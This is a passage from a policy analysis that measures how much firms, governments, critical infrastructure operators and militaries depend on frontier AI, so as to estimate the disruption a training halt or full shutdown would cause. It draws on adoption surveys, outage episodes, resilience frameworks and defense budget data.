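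Even growth rates can't be compared across the break. Adoption has risen more than twice as fast since the break as before it in percentage points, but more slowly in proportional terms, at about 3.3% a month compared with 4.2%. A tracker should therefore start a new series in November 2025 and keep the old one separate.

Figures for particular firm sizes are also noisier than the total. In September 2025, Apollo published a chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". When Willison updated it a year later, the rate for the largest firms had risen to 40.7% on the new question.

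The survey's forward-looking question has predicted adoption fairly well so far. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption at the end of June was in line with this. Around the end of 2025, firms' answers implied a rate of 22% within six months, and the survey found that rate in July. Two accurate predictions are only weak evidence that the question is reliable, but few other indicators provide any forecast.

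### Why surveys of the same economy disagree

| Series | Whom it covers | What counts as adoption | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, new question | US employers of all sizes | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% (autumn 2026) |
| Census, weighted by employment | Same | Same, counting each firm's workers | 32% (winter 2025–26) |
| Eurostat | EU firms with ten or more workers | Use of at least one listed AI technology | 20% (2025) |
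| Ramp | Ramp's US customers | A payment for AI during the month | 56.8% (October 2026) |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four rich countries | Executives' reports of active use | 69% (early 2026) |
| McKinsey | Organizations in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% (May–June 2026) |

Adoption estimates differ partly because some count all firms equally and others weight them by employment. Suppose nine firms have 10 workers each and one has 210. If only the large firm uses AI, 10% of firms have adopted it, but that firm employs 70% of the workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts adoption at 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment. The weighted figure is more relevant to the cost of a full shutdown because large firms produce more, but it counts everyone at an adopting firm, including people who never use AI.

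Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, leaves out firms with fewer than ten workers, which are the majority of firms and the least likely to use AI. Its 20% adoption figure for 2025 therefore doesn't show that Europe was ahead of the US, where the Census Bureau's figure was 17.3% that November. Eurostat also runs its survey only once a year and asks about a list of technologies that includes speech recognition and autonomous robots. Much of this is not frontier AI and would keep running after a full shutdown. The Census question has the same problem because it covers AI in general.

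The Ramp AI Index measures adoption through payments rather than survey answers, counting a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month. It covers more than 85,000 businesses. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, put the rate at 56.8% for October. Payments are harder to misreport than use, but Ramp's customers are not typical firms. Inc. Russia (2026) notes that they tend to favor digital tools, which raises the figure, and that the data exclude free tools and employees' personal subscriptions, which lowers it.

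These qualifications are easily lost. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reported that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026. That matches Ramp's figure for its own customers, but the Census rate for all US employers was less than half that.

Ramp also revises its past figures. It first reported 56% for July, but the monthly changes it reported later imply about 55%, so a tracker should download the whole series again each month.

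Survey results also depend on who answers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of their firms used AI. The consulting firm McKinsey's figure was nearly 90%, based on 1,719 respondents. According to Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, 36% of those respondents worked at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, and McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP. Its survey is a reasonable guide to adoption by big companies, but it doesn't measure the share of all firms that use AI.

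I would use the Census series for comparisons over time because its sample represents the whole country. The Bureau could easily improve it by publishing the employment-weighted rate alongside the firm count in every release.

### From use to dependence

A firm that tried a chatbot once and a firm that has dismissed its translators can both answer yes to the same question. Dependence is easier to think about as a ladder with four rungs:

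1. **Trial:** someone in the organization has used AI.
2. **Daily use:** staff use it routinely, but could do the same work in the old way.
3. **Redesigned work:** the organization has rebuilt its procedures, staffing or software around AI.
4. **Lost ability:** it could no longer do the job without AI in a reasonable time.

The big official surveys measure only the first rung. For the second and third, the best evidence comes from smaller surveys of small businesses. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training program for small firms. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% used AI (the first rung), but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations (the third). The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 63% of the users, or about 54% of the whole sample,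 used it daily (the second). Owners who sign up for a training program are probably keener than most, so all three figures may be too high for small firms in general.

Survey and spending data also suggest that most use is shallow. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over three years. Kharazian found that the median Ramp customer spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, while the median firm in the top 1% spent $10,200. That top 1% supplied 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from Ramp customers, and most of them were technology, finance and technical-services companies. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. The firms that would lose most in a full shutdown may therefore be a small, well-organized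 group, even though more than half of the sample pays for AI.

Spending also understates growth in use when prices fall. Kharazian reports that the average price per million tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for AI, fell 21% in a month. Spending on tokens rose by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. If the average price applied to both, their customers used over a quarter more tokens.

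Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for evidence of the third rung in when businesses use AI. If agents were working around the clock, businesses would use nearly as many tokens at weekends as on weekdays. Instead, token use followed the same weekly pattern as corporate card spending and fell sharply at weekends. This is good evidence that people still direct most of the work. It doesn't show that they could do without AI, because even staff who depended on it would use it less on their days off.

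Employment data are a better clue, because people who used to do the work by hand are the most obvious fallback. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of AI-using owners reported no change in their workforce and 6% reported cuts. But PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026) found that 26% of AI users had skipped a full-time hire, ended a contract, cut hours or laid someone off because of AI, and that skipped hires were about four times as common as layoffs. Layoff statistics would miss a firm that has doubled its sales without hiring, even though it no longer has enough people to do the work manually.

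No public series measures the fourth rung. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) describes the closest evidence, a US Chamber of Commerce survey in which 78% of small firms using AI said that limiting access would slow their growth. The Chamber lobbies for business, and slower growth is a much milder effect than being unable to do the job.

Studies of individual users don't fill the gap either. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions, and found severe cases of each kind in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But the study deliberately leaves out most loss of skill. For example, it does not count someone as disempowered if they have forgotten how to navigate by the stars but have GPS.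 For the purposes of a shutdown, that person is on the fourth rung, because switching off GPS would leave them lost.

The value consumers get from AI beyond what they pay for it is a rough measure of what they would miss if they lost access. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI gave American consumers $172 billion a year of this value, up from $112 billion a year earlier. That is about 0.5% of GDP, and revenue figures don't include it. Consumers would lose this value in a full shutdown but not in a training halt.

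### Government use

Governments use AI and would also have to order a halt, so their own dependence on it could directly affect the decision. US federal agencies have to publish annual inventories of their AI uses, which the White House budget office combines. The combined 2024 inventory, completed in January 2025, listed about 2,100 uses. Agencies marked about 350 of them as affecting people's rights or safety.

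In April 2025 the budget office replaced the labels "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" with a single category, "high-impact". It covers uses whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A change in the high-impact share after 2024 could therefore come from the new definition rather than a change in what agencies do. The label also brings extra duties, such as testing and human oversight, so agencies have a reason to apply it sparingly.

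Even a perfect count of the entries in the public inventory would not measure how much agencies depend on AI. One entry might be a pilot used by a single analyst and another a chatbot for a whole department. A high-impact use can be easy to replace, for example if caseworkers still check every decision the software suggests. The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

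Purchasing deals are even harder to interpret. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the whole federal government, began signing government-wide agreements with AI companies in August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots for $1 per agency for a year, Google charged 47 cents, and xAI later charged 42 cents. At those prices, spending doesn't indicate how much agencies use the products. The companies presumably hoped that civil servants would come to rely on the chatbots. The prices agencies agree to pay after an introductory deal ends would be much more informative, because an agency that could easily go back to its old methods has little reason to pay full price.

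The closest British equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which requires central departments to publish a record of each significant algorithmic tool. They had published only 33 records by January 2025. In a survey by the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, 37% of 87 public bodies had deployed AI by the autumn of 2023, and 70% were piloting or planning it. The number of records therefore shows how well departments comply with the rule, and a sudden rise might mean only that they had published overdue records. The British records don't label tools as high-impact, so nobody can compare the share of high-impact tools with the American one.

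### Interruptions as tests

Outages can show how much customers depend on AI, which surveys can measure only through self-reports. AI companies publish logs that record how long each outage lasted but not what customers did during it. On June 10, 2025, ChatGPT was slow or unavailable for more than ten hours after a routine update disconnected some of OpenAI's servers. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the world's web traffic, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude for about three hours. Neither outage visibly affected economic statistics. But people can put off most tasks for a few hours, so short outages would reveal only the most extreme dependence.

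Many customers could also have switched to a competitor during the June outage. According to Kharazian, 44.8% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6% paid OpenAI, while 56.8% paid for any AI. At least 28.6% must have paid both, which is half of those paying for AI. Kharazian adds in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* that companies find it increasingly easy to switch between models. An outage at one vendor is therefore a weak test of dependence on AI in general.

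A longer test came in 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks after an order from the data protection authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. They first estimated that Italian programmers' output halved for two working days, then recovered as many found ways around the block. In a later version with a larger sample, they found instead that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones slowed down on routine tasks. People had been using the tool for only four months, so most had kept their old skills.

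The most important test so far came in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government order on June 12 that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

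The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied, though it considered the finding minor and said its tests showed that much weaker models could find the same software flaws.

The order did not cover American users, but they lost access too. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Some US organizations had regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved them on June 26.

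Users mainly switched to other models. Anthropic's other models kept working. New sessions ran on the user's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8, while open Fable 5 sessions and requests from customers' own software failed with errors, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). The Next Web reported that developers returned to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or older Claude models, and called this a significant downgrade for heavy coding work. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, but has since recovered, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026).

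This was an easy test because Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so hardly anyone could have redesigned their work around it, and users could easily switch to good substitutes. The episode is therefore almost no evidence of how users would cope with a full shutdown. It is more like a training halt, which would also leave users with the models they already knew, and it is mildly reassuring about how they would manage in that case. Mythos 5 was probably harder to replace, because Anthropic considered it better than any other model at finding software vulnerabilities, but no one has published an account of how its users managed.

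The suspension may have given other governments a reason to build their own models. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, said that it had affected British as well as American customers, raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips. If governments do build their own models, the next order to switch one off will reach fewer users, and a halt will need more governments to agree.

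## Measuring AI in critical infrastructure

Losing Fable 5 for 18 days inconvenienced most of its users, but losing a system that runs a power grid or a hospital ward could kill people within hours. US law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, health care and financial services.

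Measuring critical infrastructure's dependence on frontier AI requires knowing which essential services rely on frontier models and how long each could operate without them. Operators publish almost nothing about either. The available figures mostly count AI of every kind, and most of that AI would keep working during a halt.

### Older machine learning and frontier models

Kroposki (2025) points out in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* that power companies have used AI for decades. They use machine learning to forecast demand, and banks use it to check card payments for fraud. Firms train these small, specialized models on their own data, and the models would keep running even if frontier AI were fully shut down.

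Predictive machine learning and large language models usually do different jobs in critical infrastructure. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partners in six other countries, uses a standard model that ranks industrial networks from sensors and valves at level 0 to corporate systems at levels 4 and 5. Predictive machine learning typically runs at levels 0 to 3, where the physical equipment is. Large language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data that operators have exported from the lower levels. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". If operators follow this advice, a full shutdown of frontier AI would disrupt a utility's offices much more than its control room. However, the document is guidance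 rather than a survey of current practice, and some operators may do otherwise.

Counting frontier AI together with other AI greatly overstates exposure to a halt. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) cites a November 2024 survey of financial firms by two British regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Around three-quarters of the firms used AI, but foundation models accounted for only about a sixth of the uses. Even that sixth overstates the use of frontier AI, because foundation models include small ones that a bank can run on its own servers.

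Counting systems that use frontier models together with those that don't can make the trend point the wrong way. Suppose a utility has 30 AI systems, three of which use frontier models. The next year it adds 12 forecasting tools that don't use frontier models and drops one of the three that do. Its AI count rises from 30 to 41, while the number of systems that a full shutdown of frontier AI would switch off falls from three to two.

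*AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)* (Nogay, 2026) proposes an index that scores a sector's autonomy from 0 to 1 by averaging four things: how independently its systems decide, how far they carry out their own decisions, how well they adapt in real time and whether they can modify themselves. Finance gets 0.80 and smart electricity grids 0.65, though Nogay describes these values as illustrative. Measured values would not help much either, because the index doesn't separate frontier AI from older automation. High-frequency trading raises the score for finance, but trading firms were using fast algorithms long before frontier models existed. The index also ignores whether anyone could take over if the systems stopped.

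Operators may sometimes not know which kind they have. Vendors now build AI into industrial devices, some of which need an internet connection to work. CISA and its partners advise operators to make vendors disclose how they have embedded AI in a product and where the model runs.

### Shelby's matrix

Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, designed his method for ordinary failures, such as a supplier's outage. He starts from rules that UK financial regulators already enforce. A firm must identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the most disruption it can tolerate. It must then show that it could stay within that limit during a severe but plausible emergency.

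Shelby would have the firm list every AI component behind each service, including those inside purchased software. These are easy to miss, because staff often adopt a tool without recording it. The firm then judges how critical each component is to the service and puts it in one of three classes:

- **Substitutable:** the firm could switch to another model or supplier with acceptable effort and time.
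- **Degradable:** the service could fall back on a reduced or non-AI method, such as manual work or fixed rules, and stay within its impact tolerance.
- **Irreducible:** there is no workable fallback, so losing the component means losing the service.

Combining the two judgments gives four tiers.

| Tier | Criticality | Class | What Shelby recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Inform the board, plan an exit and redesign the system so that it can be replaced |
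| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Keep the fallback ready and rehearse it |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Watch for the component becoming critical |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Ordinary monitoring |

The class depends on what the firm could actually do, whatever is written in its plans. Firms often cite human oversight as their fallback, but Shelby counts it only if the staff are still there, still know how to do the work and practice often enough. In one of his examples, a bank's chatbot that answers customers' first questions is in Tier 2 as long as the bank keeps a call center that can handle the volume. If the bank shrinks the call center to save money, the chatbot moves toward Tier 1 even if the software stays the same.

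Shelby also wants impact tolerances to cover wrong answers as well as outages. A model can become less accurate as circumstances change and still respond on time, so monitoring only for outages would miss the failure. A training halt could cause such failures, because operators' models might slowly go out of date. The compute caps that Scher and colleagues propose would probably still allow small updates.

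The matrix needs two changes before it can measure exposure to a full shutdown of frontier AI. One is to leave out components that don't use frontier models. In another of Shelby's examples, a bank scraps its fixed rules for monitoring payments and uses a machine-learning model instead. He puts the model in Tier 1, which is correct for his purposes, but it would keep running after a full shutdown of frontier AI.

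The other change is to stop counting a rival frontier model as a substitute, because a full shutdown would remove the rival too. A bank that uses a frontier model to read loan documents might be able to switch to either of two competitors, so Shelby would put the tool in Tier 2. But if the bank's staff can no longer read that many documents themselves, the tool belongs in Tier 1 for a full shutdown. Together, the two changes reverse the order of these two components.

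Shelby presents the matrix as a qualitative tool, and his examples are stylized, not drawn from real firms. He suggests scoring the time and effort each replacement would take, which would make the results easier to compare.

### A scale for outsiders

Researchers and campaigners can't see a bank's internal list of AI components. They can sometimes find out who acts on a model's output, though, from vendors' documents, regulatory filings, job advertisements and incident reports. That is enough for a rougher scale:

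1. **Advises a person.** The model makes a recommendation and a person decides.
2. **Acts with approval.** The model prepares an action, such as a payment or a repair order, and a person approves it.
3. **Acts alone with a tested fallback.** The operator has recently run the service without the model.
4. **Acts alone without a tested fallback.** The operator has no plan, or has never tried it.

Control rooms are mostly at the first level, as far as public documents show. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes how machine learning can give operators real-time insights and recommendations. In US control rooms, people certified by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) make the decisions.

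"Tested" needs a strict definition. One option is that the operator ran the service without the model in the past year and stayed within its own time limit. If there is no evidence either way, the right entry is "unknown", because putting every secretive operator at level 4 would make secrecy look like dependence.

Approval can also be a formality. An employee who must review 960 actions in an eight-hour shift has 30 seconds for each, and will probably approve most of them without checking carefully. If the operator reports how often staff reject the model's proposals, a rate close to zero could mean either that the proposals are excellent or that staff aren't checking them.

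The scale's biggest weakness is that a system's autonomy doesn't show how much its operators depend on it. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A model that only gives advice could therefore be harder to do without than one that acts alone while a practiced team stands by. Recording the date of the last test at every level, including the first two, would catch some of these cases.

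### A power company, a hospital and a bank

The operators in this table are invented, and so are all of the values.

| Operator | AI component | Frontier model? | Level | Effect of a full shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power company | Forecasts demand | No | 1 | None |
| Power company | Summarizes control-room alarms | Yes | 1 | Staff read the raw alarms |
| Power company | Charges and discharges batteries | No | 3 | None |
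| Hospital | Flags suspected strokes on scans | No | 1 | None |
| Hospital | Drafts doctors' notes | Yes | 2 | Doctors lose 8% of their time |
| Hospital | Prepares bills for insurers | Yes | 4 | Income stops, with cash for 45 days |
| Bank | Blocks suspicious card payments | No | 4 | None |
| Bank | Answers customers' questions | Yes | 3 | Call center takes over |
| Bank | Checks new customers' documents | Yes | 4 | Backlog passes its limit on the fourth day |

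All three operators use AI, so a survey would show 100% adoption. Five of the nine components use frontier models, and only two of those act alone without a tested fallback. A training halt would not switch any of them off.

The power company may be less safe than it looks because its fallback depends on the weather. Kroposki notes that even regular weather can cause many alarms, so staff who read them unaided on a calm day might not keep up in a storm. Storms can also be worse than planners expect. In Texas in February 2021, by his figures, demand reached 69 gigawatts, above the 67 gigawatts expected for an extreme winter peak.

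The hospital has 200 doctors, and drafting notes by hand would take each of them 40 minutes a day. That is 133 hours a day in total, about 8% of their working time. Patients would wait longer, but the hospital could keep treating them. The billing system has no tested fallback, which puts it at level 4, but the hospital could hire temporary staff to prepare bills within 30 days, before its cash runs out.

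The bank receives 2,000 documents a day, and one employee can check 25. It would need 80 people to do the work by hand but has kept only 20, who can check 500. Without the model, the backlog would grow by 1,500 a day and pass the bank's limit of 5,000 on the fourth day. Hiring and training 60 more people would take months. The hospital's billing system and the bank's document checker are both at level 4, but only the bank would break down. The level is therefore not enough without knowing how long the service can last without the model and how long the operator needs to restore it.

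Cybersecurity is harder to place on the scale. Shelby reports that the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury warned in May 2026 that frontier models' hacking abilities already exceed those of a skilled human. Operators may need similarly capable models to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. In a full shutdown, law-abiding operators would lose these tools, but criminals with copied model weights might keep theirs. The tools could therefore be among the hardest to give up, even though no essential service runs directly on them. How much this matters depends on whether the shutdown also stops most attackers from using such models.

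### What public data show

Five kinds of public source bear on dependence in energy, health and finance.

| Source | Latest value | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) list of AI-enabled medical devices | About 1,250 devices in mid-2025, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology | Counts authorizations, not use |
| UK survey of AI in finance | About 75% of firms used AI in 2024, and about a sixth of uses involved foundation models | Two years old, with little on fallbacks |
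| EU list of critical technology suppliers to finance | 19 suppliers in November 2025 | No separate figures for AI |
| ERCOT and CISA papers on AI in grid and industrial control | No counts | Describe uses and good practice |
| New York utilities' reports on AI | First reports due in November 2026 | No fallback tests in the announced requirements |

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices is the easiest of these indicators to misuse. Most of the devices are specialized image-analysis tools that a halt would not cover, so the list's yearly growth can overstate how quickly medicine is coming to depend on frontier AI. The list also omits much of the AI that is relevant, including most of the software that drafts doctors' notes, because the FDA generally doesn't regulate that software as a medical device. The FDA has said that it will look for ways to tag devices that use foundation models,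 which would make the list more useful.

The UK survey is better because it separates foundation models and includes questions about autonomy. Shelby reports that most uses involved some autonomous decision-making, but firms described only a small fraction as fully autonomous. Those categories are close to the levels above, but the published results don't show how autonomous the foundation models were.

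### Concentration among a few suppliers

The EU list comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a law on technology failures in finance. European supervisors choose suppliers for it partly by how hard they would be to replace. The first list has 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Their absence is weak evidence that banks don't depend on them, because banks can buy access to their models through the cloud companies.

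The same law requires financial firms to report their technology contracts to supervisors. For contracts that support important functions, firms must record whether they could replace the supplier and what would happen if the service stopped. This is almost exactly the information the Financial Stability Board could not find in early 2025. However, supervisors keep the individual reports confidential, and the forms sort contracts by type of IT service, with no category for AI. Adding an AI category and publishing totals would create the first real data series on how easily firms could replace their AI suppliers.

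In the 2024 UK survey, the three most common suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named and 44% of the model providers. Shelby argues that a firm should assess all its uses of such a supplier together. If one model supports a bank's chatbot, office software and document checks, losing it might be serious even if no single use is critical. No bank can see how many others rely on the same supplier, so only a regulator can judge the risk to the whole sector.

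Concentration among AI providers would make a full shutdown easier to enforce, because governments would have fewer companies to deal with. It could also make dependence on AI easier to measure. A government could ask a handful of AI developers and cloud companies which of their customers provide essential services and how much AI each one uses, instead of surveying thousands of hospitals and utilities. The answers would leave out models built into other vendors' products, and they would not show how well operators could function without AI.

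### Reporting rules

In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). The reports will have to distinguish types of AI, such as machine learning and generative AI, a distinction missing from most other sources. The commission was worried partly about "growing dependency" itself, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

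WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state's regulator for a similar review in October. They know that utilities use AI, but the extent of that use is not public. They want details of each system, the level of human oversight and any outside vendors. If the regulator agrees, an outsider might be able to place most of the state's systems at level 1, 2 or above.

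Telling level 3 from level 4 would take a few more questions:

- Does the system use a general-purpose model, and who supplies it?
- When did the operator last run the service without it?
- How long did the switch take, and what went wrong?
- How long could the service continue in that state?

CISA and its partners recommend failsafes that return a process to ordinary automation or manual control, so an operator that had followed their advice could answer all four questions.

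The electricity industry is also writing its own standards. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the industry, is developing a risk framework that will define autonomy levels and provide templates for recording evidence. The project's founding members include NERC, the grid operators PJM and MISO, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. Shared definitions would let regulators compare utilities. But the project aims to establish whether AI is ready for a utility to use, which doesn't show whether the utility could later do without it.

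A public register of utilities with no fallback would help attackers choose targets, so regulators should publish only sector totals, such as the number of systems at each level. Operators would also have an incentive to report fallback tests they had not run, so regulators would need to see the test records.

### Outage drills

Drills would provide better evidence than questionnaires, and much of what they require already exists. NERC runs a large emergency exercise called GridEx every two years. US hospitals generally have to test their emergency plans twice a year, and UK banks test severe scenarios against their impact tolerances. Each of these tests could add a scenario in which frontier models from every supplier are unavailable for two weeks.

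The one-day shutdown test suggested earlier for ordinary firms would miss failures that take longer to develop. The hypothetical bank would pass, with a backlog of 1,500 documents against a limit of 5,000, but would break down three days later if the AI stayed off. Drills should therefore record how fast work piles up as well as whether the service survived the day. They should also take place at busy times, since a grid operator that copes without AI in mild weather may not cope in a storm.

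Hospitals could roughly measure how much skill staff have lost by having them do a sample of cases by hand while the AI handles the same cases in parallel, then comparing the time taken and the errors. Reporting rules and adoption surveys don't capture this loss, and hospitals can't safely test for it by removing AI tools from wards.

The main obstacle is cost. To pass a two-week drill, the hypothetical bank would have to keep dozens of people trained for work that the AI normally does, and competition gives it little reason to. Regulators can justify the requirement without taking a position on halting AI, because the bank would need the same staff after a cyberattack or a supplier's bankruptcy. The rule would also change what it measured, since every fallback that operators maintained would make a full shutdown less disruptive.

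## Measuring military dependence and defense contracts

Armed forces already practice fighting without equipment that an enemy might jam or destroy, so they may cope with a full shutdown of frontier AI better than a bank would. But the results of these exercises are usually secret. Outsiders can see some of what a military buys, but published US figures range from about $8 million to more than $100 billion, depending on the stage of spending and the definition of AI.

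### From request to payment

Money for a US weapon or software system passes through five stages:

1. **Request:** the president asks Congress for an amount.
2. **Appropriation:** Congress passes a law that provides money. A separate authorization act approves programs and amounts but usually provides none.
3. **Ceiling:** the Pentagon signs a contract that sets the most it can spend, without promising to spend it.
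4. **Obligation:** the Pentagon legally commits itself to pay a certain amount, often in installments.
5. **Payment:** the government pays the supplier, usually after the supplier has delivered the work.

Obligations are a much better guide to how much the Pentagon is buying than budget requests and contract ceilings, which make headlines because they are large and come first.

The Pentagon's first agreements with frontier developers had ceilings far above the amounts it obligated. In June 2025 it announced an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, and in July it offered Anthropic, Google and xAI the same, for a combined ceiling of $800 million. But the Pentagon had obligated just under $2 million to OpenAI (Breaking Defense, 2025). The official notice for the other three, the Department of War's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), lists $1,999,998 each. (The Trump administration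 uses "Department of War" as a second name for the Defense Department.) The four companies therefore had a legal claim to about $8 million, or 1% of the ceiling.

| Company | Ceiling | Obligated at signing | Total obligated in latest record | Record last updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $200 million | $1,999,998 | About $2.0 million | March 2026 |
| Anthropic | $200 million | $1,999,998 | About $2.0 million | August 2025 |
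| Google | $200 million | $1,999,998 | About $2.0 million | August 2025 |
| xAI (listed as AIQ Phase LLC) | $200 million | $1,999,998 | About $2.0 million | August 2025 |

The later figures come from HigherGov, a database of government contracts. By March 2026 the Pentagon had extended OpenAI's agreement by a year and raised its value by one dollar. The other three records are too old to show whether the Pentagon has since obligated more money.

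The $8 million is a minimum for what the Pentagon spends on frontier models. Other offices sign their own deals, and in October 2025 US Cyber Command obligated $3.5 million to OpenAI for training on its AI platform, according to HigherGov. That was more than OpenAI had received under its $200 million agreement. Some spending also goes to other companies, such as the data-analysis company Palantir, whose software brought Claude to the military, according to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Public databases also leave out classified contracts.

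A wider count gives a much larger number but has the same gap between ceilings and obligations. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counts federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions include "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The government had obligated $7.2 billion on these contracts, out of a potential $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for about 99% of the potential value. But a keyword search includes any product that an official describes as AI, even tools that a halt would not affect, and misses frontier models inside software whose description doesn't mention AI.

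### The budget lines for AI and autonomy

The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy for fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026). The money was spread over 348 separate budget lines, according to *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025), although CDO Magazine (2025) described it as the first dedicated budget line for such technology. The count is based on a search of budget documents for words such as "autonomous" and "remotely operated". A comparable figure for another year requires repeating the search with the same words.

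The table breaks down that request and adds the main items for fiscal year 2027. The last column is a rough judgment.

| Fiscal year | Item | Request | Use of frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Aerial drones | $9.4 billion | Little |
| 2026 | Uncrewed boats, submarines and ground vehicles | $2.6 billion | Little |
| 2026 | Software that lets these systems operate | $1.2 billion | Some at most |
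| 2026 | AI and automation technologies | $0.2 billion | Unclear |
| 2027 | Drones and defenses against them | $75 billion | Little |
| 2027 | AI and joint command and control | $58.5 billion | Probably substantial |

Drones and other uncrewed vehicles made up about 90% of the 2026 total. Many carry small models for navigation or target recognition that would keep working if all frontier AI were shut down. The AI and automation item was only about 1.5% of the total, and even that may include older software.

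The 2027 request includes $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests and develops drones, but only $1 billion of that is in the base budget. The rest is "mandatory" funding, which Congress would have to provide through reconciliation, a special procedure that lets a simple majority in the Senate pass a budget bill. The full $54.6 billion would be a 24,070% increase over the $225.9 million the office received in 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The base amount alone would still more than quadruple the office's budget.

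The same caution applies to the whole request. The Pentagon asked for $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027, including $350 billion in mandatory funds, compared with $1.01 trillion enacted for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). By early September 2026, a month before the fiscal year began, Congress had passed neither an authorization nor an appropriations act. Some members supported reconciliation, but Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on defense spending, told Air Force officials to put their priorities in the base budget or a supplemental request.

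The most relevant item for a halt is $46 billion for what the Pentagon calls a "sovereign AI arsenal". According to MeriTalk, this is a multi-year effort that makes up most of the $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control. The money could pay for chips and data centers as well as models, and military data centers can also run older software. The $58.5 billion also covers the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analyzing battlefield data and finding targets. The Pentagon began the program behind it, Project Maven, in 2017, before frontier language models existed, so not all of its budget can count as spending on them.

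These items also overlap. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". Most of that is probably the mandatory money for the drone office and the AI arsenal, which would total $99.6 billion if the whole arsenal is mandatory. Adding the $102.5 billion to the figures in the table would therefore count most of it twice.

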